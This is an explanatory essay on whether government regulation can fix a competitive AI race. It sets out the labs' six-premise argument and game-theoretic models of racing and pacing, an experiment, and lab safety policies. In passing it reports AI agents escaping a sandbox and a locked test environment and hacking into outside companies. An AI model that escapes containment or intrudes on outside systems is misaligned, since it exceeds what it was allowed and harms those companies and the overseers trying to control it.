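# Can government regulation fix an AI race that competition makes unsafe?

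## What is the argument that an AI race needs government rules?

Several frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, are asking governments to regulate them. As VandeHei and Allen (2026) observe in *AI leaders beg*, most firms since the beginnings of capitalism have fought limits on competition, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, now plead for them. The two labs' rivals include Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

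The labs' explanation is that they are in an AI race, a competition in which each developer gains by reaching a new level of capability before the others, and that the race punishes anyone who slows down for safety. Spelled out, the argument has six premises:

1. Competition rewards speed over care.
2. Restraint by one company costs it dearly and achieves little.
3. Voluntary agreements between companies do not hold.
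4. A rule that binds all competitors removes the penalty for care.
5. Government can write and enforce such a rule without private interests turning it to their own ends.
6. Rivals abroad do not undo it.

The conclusion is that government should impose a common rule, one that binds every competing developer at once. The strong form of the argument depends on all six premises, so a critic who rejects even one can reject the conclusion.

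### An everyday case

Suppose several trucking firms serve the same towns, and customers choose whichever delivers soonest. A firm can deliver sooner by keeping its drivers at the wheel for sixteen hours. The firm bears some of the added risk, in wrecked trucks and injured drivers, but much of it falls on other people on the road, who had no say in the schedule. Economists call this an externality, meaning a harm that falls on people other than the one who chose the action. The firm has little reason to consider that harm when it sets its drivers' hours.

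Now suppose that the owners dislike the crashes too, and that each would gladly send their drivers home after ten hours if the others did the same. Nobody goes first, because the first firm to cut its hours would lose customers to the rest, and one rested fleet among many tired ones would hardly make the road safer. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all changed their behaviour, but nobody gains by changing alone.

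In theory, a legal limit of ten hours would solve the problem by creating a level playing field, where no competitor gains an advantage by being less careful. The owners might well lobby for the limit themselves, since it would cost their rivals as much as it cost them. For the same reason, the labs' request can make commercial as well as moral sense.

But the limit works only under three conditions. Someone has to check the logbooks. The largest firm must not write the rule, because it may add paperwork that a firm with two trucks cannot afford. And the road must not fill up with trucks from across the border whose drivers have no limit on their hours. Premises 5 and 6 apply these conditions to AI.

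### The premises as the labs put them

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the argument's most prominent advocate, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee, wrote in a comment that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that competitive pressure by default favours the company or country willing to "move fastest and accept the most risk".

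Neither company opposes competition itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman credit commercial competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says competition can also encourage care, through a "Race to the Top" in which a lab's responsible practices attract recruits and customers, so rivals copy them. He calls this a powerful counterweight to the race to the bottom, but he evidently doesn't think it is sufficient, since he asks for legislation in the same essay. So premise 1, as Amodei holds it, is that the race to the bottom is the stronger of the two pressures.

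Premise 2 concerns unilateral restraint, where one developer slows down or spends more on safety while its rivals remain free not to. It contains two claims. The first is that restraint puts the developer at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running models), and the company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The second claim is that restraint is futile, because the labs that did not slow down go on creating the danger. The first claim can be true without the second, since a lab could lose ground to its rivals and still do some good, for instance by setting an example. That is roughly the hope behind the race to the top.

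The advocates do not quite agree on premise 3. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei as saying, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Altman welcomed federal safety standards but said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a pact among labs to slow down might violate it. Amodei therefore thinks that some kinds of coordination need government support even if every lab is willing.

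Premise 4 links the problem to the remedy. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious labs from being left behind, and Amodei expects coordinated pacing to give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Pacing here means slowing capability progress, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

The labs are less confident about government itself. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, so regulation can be both burdensome and ineffective. He calls this the Hayekian point, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. He also wants any power to block a model to include protections against political favouritism. Premise 5 must therefore assume that the regulator is competent as well as honest, because a regulator that no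 company controls could still write a useless rule.

Amodei also puts a limit on premise 6. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead those of authoritarian states, chiefly China. He warns that if they slow by more, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On this view, a purely domestic rule can provide some extra time, and how much depends on the size of the lead.

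### Which premises the critics reject

Free-market critics deny premise 1. They argue that a competitive market already makes carelessness expensive, because customers avoid products that fail, courts award damages and insurers charge reckless clients more. Many also reject premise 5, arguing, following Hayek, that officials cannot know enough to set the right rule.

Capture critics reject premise 5 for a different reason. Regulatory capture is regulation made or run in the interest of the regulated firms instead of the public, and these critics suspect that the labs want rules they can afford and smaller competitors cannot. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, has made this charge against Amodei's plan and objects to having the rule at all. Some people who favour regulation make the charge too. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the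 AI Frontier*, call the large companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", yet they propose their own structure for safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers Amodei's line about a race to the bottom with "Yes, absolutely", but objects to letting the industry write the rule and police itself, noting that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

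China hawks deny premise 6. They argue that if American labs slow down and Chinese labs do not, the race will continue with a worse leader. Sacks, among others, made this argument in September 2026, and he also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. That dare makes sense only if premise 2 is false and one lab can slow down without losing too much, or premise 3 is false and two labs can agree to slow down and keep their word.

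### Who has asked for rules, 2023 to 2026

Altman made an early request for regulation on 16 May 2023, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that government intervention "will be critical to mitigate the risks" of increasingly powerful AI, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*. He proposed an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. He wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train such systems, including his own, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*. Senator Dick Durbin called it "historic" that a company had come to Congress pleading for regulation, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI CEO In 'Historic' Move Calls For Regulation Before Congress*.

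Amodei testified to the same subcommittee that July. He warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to produce, and asked for secure supply chains and government-funded testing of the most powerful systems, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023).

For the next few years Anthropic backed a milder policy of transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei's reason was that detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the risks that mattered. In the June 2026 essay he said that stage was over and asked for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that oversees aircraft safety. Qualified outsiders would test any model above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block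 the release of a dangerous one. He based his argument on danger to the public, by analogy with cars, aircraft and drugs, and hardly at all on commercial rivalry between American labs.

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saying that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

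The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, so that the option would exist if the world needed it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to a count that thezvi reproduces, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's signed. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate.

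On 12 September, Amodei went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the slowdown should begin, because AI had started to speed up the development of its successors and the OpenAI break-in had shown what a more capable swarm of agents might do. His plan had three steps. First, labs would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

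The replies came within nine hours, by Berkowitz's account. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed early in the afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier", and OpenAI soon said it would take embedded evaluators too. In the evening Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and the details needed working through. He had already proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry, which Siegler (2026) mentions in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. On 21 September OpenAI called for shared national and international standards, with the United States in the lead, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Eight days later the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

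Amodei wants Congress to pass a law covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. By pacing he means that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so, not that companies halt training or technical progress. He opposes the compulsory pause and the ban on the most advanced AI that Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for. In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first, because the benefits are large, and because he believes safe development is possible.

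Other statements came out the same day. Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and that a lab prove its safeguards work before it crosses each limit. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the UK would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", under which developers would disclose risks and independent experts would check their work, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Hassabis endorsed Burnham's call. The proposals differ greatly in detail. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

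## When does competition make one company's restraint irrational?

The first two premises are that competition rewards speed over care, and that a company that slows down alone loses a lot and achieves little. We need evidence to know whether companies actually put speed ahead of care, but we can use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to work out whether doing so would be rational. The answer depends mostly on how much a company gains by getting ahead and how much of the resulting danger it bears itself.

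### A game with two companies

Suppose two labs must each choose to be careful or fast, and neither knows what the other will do. The table gives the value of each choice to the lab that makes it, with higher numbers being better.

| | The rival is careful | The rival is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Careful** | 6 | 1 |
| **Fast** | 8 | 3 |

If both labs are careful, each gets 6. If only one is fast, it takes most of the market and gets 8, and the careful lab gets 1. If both are fast, neither gains an advantage and both run a greater risk, so each gets 3.

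A lab does better by being fast whether it expects its rival to be careful (8 points instead of 6) or fast (3 instead of 1). Two sensible labs therefore both choose speed and get 3 points each, when they could have had 6 each by both being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a lab that was certain its rival would be careful would still gain 2 points by being fast.

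Now suppose that a lab racing alone could cause a disaster that harms the lab as well as everyone else. This lowers the lone racer's payoff from 8 to 5, while the other payoffs stay the same. A lab should now be careful if it expects its rival to be careful, since 6 beats 5, but it should still be fast if it expects its rival to be fast. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, and it has two stable outcomes, one where both labs are careful and one where both are fast. Both labs prefer the careful outcome and neither gains by leaving it, so in principle they can stay there without penalties if each is confident that the other will be careful.

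Each lab needs to be fairly confident that its rival will be careful before it chooses care itself. If a lab puts the chance of that at *q*, the expected value of care is 6*q* + 1(1 − *q*) and that of speed is 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*). Care is the better choice only when *q* is above two thirds. Two labs that both want to slow down may therefore race anyway because each doubts the other.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, calculates how dangerous AI must be before the race turns from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Let *W* be the value of building the most powerful AI first and safely, *D* the size of the loss in a disaster, and *p* the chance that building it causes one. If the rival has paused, building alone is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, and pausing is worth zero. So pausing is better when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W*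 + *D*). This threshold is 10 percent if a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and 1 percent if it would be 99 times as bad. The essay notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, so by their own estimates they may be playing the assurance game.

That conclusion depends on what the players care about. A commenter under the essay objected that someone who expects advanced AI to keep them from dying of old age might value winning almost as much as they fear disaster, which would push the threshold towards 50 percent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gets a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that a competitor values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. With that goal, anyone who pauses alone falls behind, and the risk of disaster isn't counted. A company that ignores the risk, or regards it as someone else's loss, will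 play the first game however large the true risk is.

Some remarks by lab leaders fit the assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Hassabis answered, "I think so." Amodei said, "I would prefer that." Taken literally, these are the preferences of an assurance game, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would use its rivals' pause to pull ahead. But both men were speaking on a conference stage, and their answers did not commit them to pausing.

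### How much speed carelessness buys

The formal literature on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

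A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with zero enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest version is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a little safety gains a better chance of winning, and the gain is larger when μ is small, because the teams are then close in skill and a small difference in score decides the race. But the team also makes its AI more dangerous in the one case in *n* that it would have won anyway. These two effects balance when

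*s* = μ / (*en*),

and if μ is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

With three teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. That chance would fall to 25 percent with two teams, or to zero with three teams and half the enmity. Competition alone therefore doesn't guarantee carelessness. Premise 1 fails in this model when skill matters much more than cutting corners, or when the teams don't greatly mind losing to each other.

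In the same three-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent to about 63 percent if teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team can see how close the second team is, and it takes fewer precautions if the race is close. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later analysis, adds that teams may learn that they are far apart, and then they compete less. It finds that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

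### The value of a month's delay

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team chooses its level of safety once, and that more safety makes it slower. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast labs choose to go, which is the choice now under debate. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) to use for making its models more capable. Gan fixes safety research at 5 percent of compute, and the rest serves customers. A lab that uses less compute for capability finishes later, but safety knowledge has more time to build up before each new level of danger.

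Each lab maximises the product of three quantities:

(chance that no lab causes a catastrophe) × (discount for waiting) × (*B* + Π*p*)

Here *B* is the value that a lab keeps whoever wins the race, Π is the extra prize for commercial leadership, and *p* is the lab's chance of winning that prize. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stakes. *B* gives a lab a reason to slow down, while Π and *p* give it reasons to hurry.

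Gan then asks when a lab would accept one more month of delay. Let *V* be the amount by which that month reduces the cumulative hazard, meaning the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period, if the entire industry takes it. A racing lab accepts the month only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

*N* is the number of labs, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it arrives a month later. κ (kappa) measures how much timing matters. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*^κ, where *e* here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. π is the share of the industry's total value that depends on winning the prize, or Π/(Π + *NB*).

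The condition comes from comparing what one lab loses and gains by taking a month longer. It loses *r* because its payoff comes later, and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* because its rivals become more likely to win. It gains only *V*/*N*, because its own research creates one *N*th of the danger. Multiplying both sides of this comparison by *N* gives the formula.

A common rule changes the calculation in two ways. All the labs slow down together, so nobody's chance of winning changes and the prize drops out. And the danger falls by the full *V*. The labs as a group should then accept the month whenever

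*V* ≥ *r*.

Gan's main case has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a κ of 0.075 and a π of one half. A racing lab then rejects any month of delay that cuts the cumulative hazard by less than 0.083. Under a common rule, a cut of 0.0025 is enough to justify the delay. The three labs would therefore agree to a month of delay that cuts the hazard by an amount between those two figures, but none of them would delay alone.

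The gap between the two conditions makes a great difference to the outcome:

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the last row, capability research nearly stops. The labs still finish because Gan assumes their total compute doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes large.

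The common rule in this model maximises the labs' joint payoff, which excludes the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone else. Labs with no concern for the public would therefore still want the rule, which supports the idea that a request for regulation can be both sincere and self-interested. For the same reason, the rule that is best for the labs may not be best for everyone.

### What one lab can achieve alone

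Gan tests the futility claim in premise 2 by having one lab adopt the slow pace of the common rule while its two rivals choose their own. The rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what the common rule would achieve. Milder restraint gives a similar proportion. If one lab cuts its research to 10 percent of compute, the probability falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three labs do.

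In the model, one company's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 points, so it is not futile. Much of the benefit comes from making one of three dangerous projects much safer. The rivals' reaction is less dependable. Gan finds that they respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of a lab's value, and by speeding up if it is small. The main case is exactly on the boundary between the two.

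The payoff formula can also be used to estimate roughly how much a lab loses by restraining itself. A lab that follows the common rule alone finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of the prize drops from one in three to about 1 percent. But the expected value of its whole stake falls by only about a fifth, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 25 to 43 percent and the lab keeps *B* even if it loses the race. Each rival's expected value roughly doubles. If the lab instead cuts its research only to 10 percent of compute, its chance of the prize falls to about 19 percent, but its expected value falls by no more than about 3 percent.

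On these assumptions, a lab that slows down alone loses, and its rivals get most of the benefit, but the lab isn't ruined. The size of its loss depends heavily on *B*. If investors and staff would leave a lab that fell four years behind, *B* would shrink and the loss would be much closer to the one the labs describe.

Gan also finds a way to remove the incentive to race without limiting speed. If every lab published its capability findings at once, all of them would work from the same frontier, so no lab could get ahead and there would be no prize to compete for. Each lab's research would also advance everyone's models, so each would bear the full danger that its work added. The labs would then voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan lists three ways in which reality falls short of this ideal: publication takes time, labs keep some findings private, and foreign competitors can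 read the published ones. Still, the ideal case shows that the theory allows remedies other than the one in premise 4.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research. Gan then sets κ to the value that makes that choice rational. So the figure of 8.3 percent shows how strong the pull of the prize would have to be if labs were racing this hard, but it can't show that they are.

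The conclusions weaken when the assumed danger is smaller. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at racing speed. A racing lab then accepts a month of delay if it cuts the hazard by 1.7 percent, about seven times the reduction required under the common rule, compared with 33 times before. The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25 to 3.8 percent, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 before. If the assumed probability is below about 12 percent, no value of κ can explain why labs would choose the assumed speed.

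The main cause of the racing also depends on this probability. Labs hurry partly to win the prize and partly because most of the danger they create falls on their competitors. At 75 percent, removing the prize contest alone would cut research to 0.33 percent of compute, while making each lab bear all the danger it creates would cut it only to 3.1 percent. At 25 percent, the second change would cut research more than the first. Because nobody knows the probability, a policy could target the weaker cause and achieve less.

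The labs in Gan's model don't consider revenue from customers. Compute spent on research can't serve paying users, so a lab that counted the lost revenue might race less. Gan also assumes that each lab sets its research share once and keeps to it, so a lab can't speed up or slow down in response to the others.

The most important assumption is probably that delay is useful. In Gan's main case, safety knowledge accumulates month by month and protects every later model. If it didn't accumulate, each extra month would only prolong the time spent with dangerous systems, *V* would be negative, and neither a racing lab nor an industry under a common rule would want to slow down. People who doubt that safety research can use the time well therefore have a reason, unrelated to competition, to reject pacing.

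### More rivals, fewer rivals

Gan's results depend on the number of labs. When two labs race, they devote 11 percent of their compute to capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. When four or five labs race, they use as much compute as they can for capability research, and the probability is 81 percent. Each additional lab gives the others one more competitor to take the prize from and makes each lab responsible for a smaller share of the danger.

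*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result in a different way. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the paper's model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which raises their chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction of them into speed.

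They also identify a critical market size above which a firm can expect to lose rather than gain from reaching AGI, but races anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, "so, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that a higher shared risk of catastrophe deters neither the United States nor China from racing. In the assurance game, fear of disaster made a lab willing to stop if its rival stopped, but in these papers it makes no difference to a lab that expects its rival to go on.

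Theorists disagree about whether more competitors always make a race more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams can lower the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks to compensate. In *Competitively irresponsible*, Polborn (2025) finds that two competitors are enough to create the danger and that further players reduce the recklessness. How reckless the group can become depends only on its most reckless member. A rule that drove small labs out of the market would therefore make the race safer in some of these models and more dangerous in others.

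The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also contradicts part of premise 2. In this model, if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its rivals' best response is to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The commitment must be one the firm can't quietly abandon, because merely announcing good intentions gives rivals no reason to change their plans.

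### When companies slow down without a rule

Real labs can watch each other and react, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show how much this matters in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They study two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant rate *g*, slower than the capabilities of a racing firm. The firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits for as long as the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle, and face no such risk otherwise.

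A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard, and find two cutoffs:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- If the hazard lies between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
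- If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

In an equilibrium, no firm can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The factor 1 − *g* measures how quickly a racing firm gets ahead of safety research. The first cutoff contains α − β because each firm gains that amount when both advance together. The second contains α alone because a firm gives up that amount by standing still while its rival races regardless.

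Below the first cutoff, each firm earns more when both race than when both pace, so they face no dilemma and neither would want a rule that slowed them both. The labs' argument that they would like to be careful but competition prevents them doesn't apply here. The public might still want such a rule, because the firms in this model consider only their own profits and not the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

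It describes the middle case quite well. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9. Two firms that start level earn 0.40 each if both pace and about 0.345 each if both race. But a leading firm that slows down until a racing rival catches up, and then has to race, earns 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the start. So it doesn't slow down unless it expects the rival to respond. This is the assurance game again, and the same two firms could end up either both pacing or both racing.

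Above the second cutoff, premise 2 fails. A leading firm does better by holding back for a while, even against a rival that never will, because the danger it avoids matters more to it than the lead it gives up. This case is more likely when safety research progresses faster. It is also more likely when the firm is more patient, because the risk grows the longer a race goes on.

Restraint also has to start in time. Fudenberg and Koh find that a leader whose capabilities are already far ahead of safety research may race forever, even where pacing is an equilibrium, because safety would take too long to catch up and the firm would risk disaster throughout the wait.

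For moderate hazards, Fudenberg and Koh prove that two firms that start level with safety research can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both prefer it to racing. The threat that the other will race deters each firm from cheating. This seriously challenges the labs' argument, because it implies that two labs that truly want to slow down can do so without government. But the result assumes that each firm immediately sees what the other is doing, and labs often have internal models that outsiders don't know about. If there is a delay between building a model and revealing it, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. At moderate hazards, a long enough delay makes pacing impossible, though at high hazards pacing survives any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by shortening the delay.

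This seems to conflict with the earlier result that information makes races more dangerous. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only affect that choice. Firms that compete repeatedly can use the same knowledge to reward restraint and respond to cheating.

Even firms that can observe each other well may not trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can never restart once they stop, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race to the end. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that can quickly see its rival stop has a reason to wait for the rival to stop first. At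 moderate levels of trust, a small improvement in monitoring can eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and only a larger improvement restores it.

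## Do AI companies in fact give up safety when rivals press them?

A proper test of premise 1 would compare the same lab with and without rivals, which nobody can do. The best substitutes are a game that volunteers played for small sums of money and the labs' record of what they promised and what they did.

### An AI race for a two-pound prize

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through the website Prolific and analysed the choices of 338. The participants played in pairs, each as a company racing the other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more tokens each round, 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on,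 each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player who had gone further won 100 tokens, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

A player who won or tied also risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair.

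| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices after round 1 | Expected tokens each if both always play Safe | Expected tokens each if both always play Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

The last two columns are calculated from the payoffs for a race of nine rounds, the expected length. At the lowest risk, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so there is no dilemma. At the higher levels, two reckless players do far worse, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. The payoffs make Unsafe tempting. In a nine-round race with a 90 percent maximum risk, a player who chose Unsafe just once against an opponent who never did would win the whole prize at a 10 percent risk, and could expect 99 tokens instead of 59.

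Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that a separate gambling task would predict who chose Unsafe. Neither prediction came true. They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. But the effect is about half as large, and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057), in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless overall than others.

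The finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant in one version of the full model (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate is reversed, with those who were ahead slightly more inclined to choose it again. In the simpler models, which estimate a single effect of position for all players, that effect is not significant. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that recklessness spreads between rivals, but not much that falling behind causes it.

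The experiment also can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition, because every participant had a rival. Someone playing alone might also have taken the option that paid more per round. The players also differed from AI companies in ways that could make a company either less or more careful than they were. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt many other people, so a company has less reason to be careful than these players had. But a company also has lawyers, worried employees and a reputation, and it can think for months about a choice that the players had to make within two minutes.

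### What the labs promise to do alone

Frontier labs publish policies that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the precautions each one requires. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or hacking needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt work on such a model until it has specified those safeguards.

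The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that one company's safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous model has been released, not by pointing to lost business. The first condition makes the clause narrower than it may sound, since OpenAI can't use it just to keep up with rivals. The last condition is less reassuring, because safeguards may not have to be strong to be stronger than a careless rival's. If every lab had the same clause, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them.

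Anthropic has retreated further from acting alone. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the precautions that the company plans to take whatever others do from a more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the longer list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason, which is close to premise 2, is that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this "has not yet arisen", so it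 gave up the pledge in anticipation of the problem. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor added that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns, suggesting that no single company could slow down without regulators.

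Anthropic replaced the old pledge with promises that depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all its researchers or that have doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

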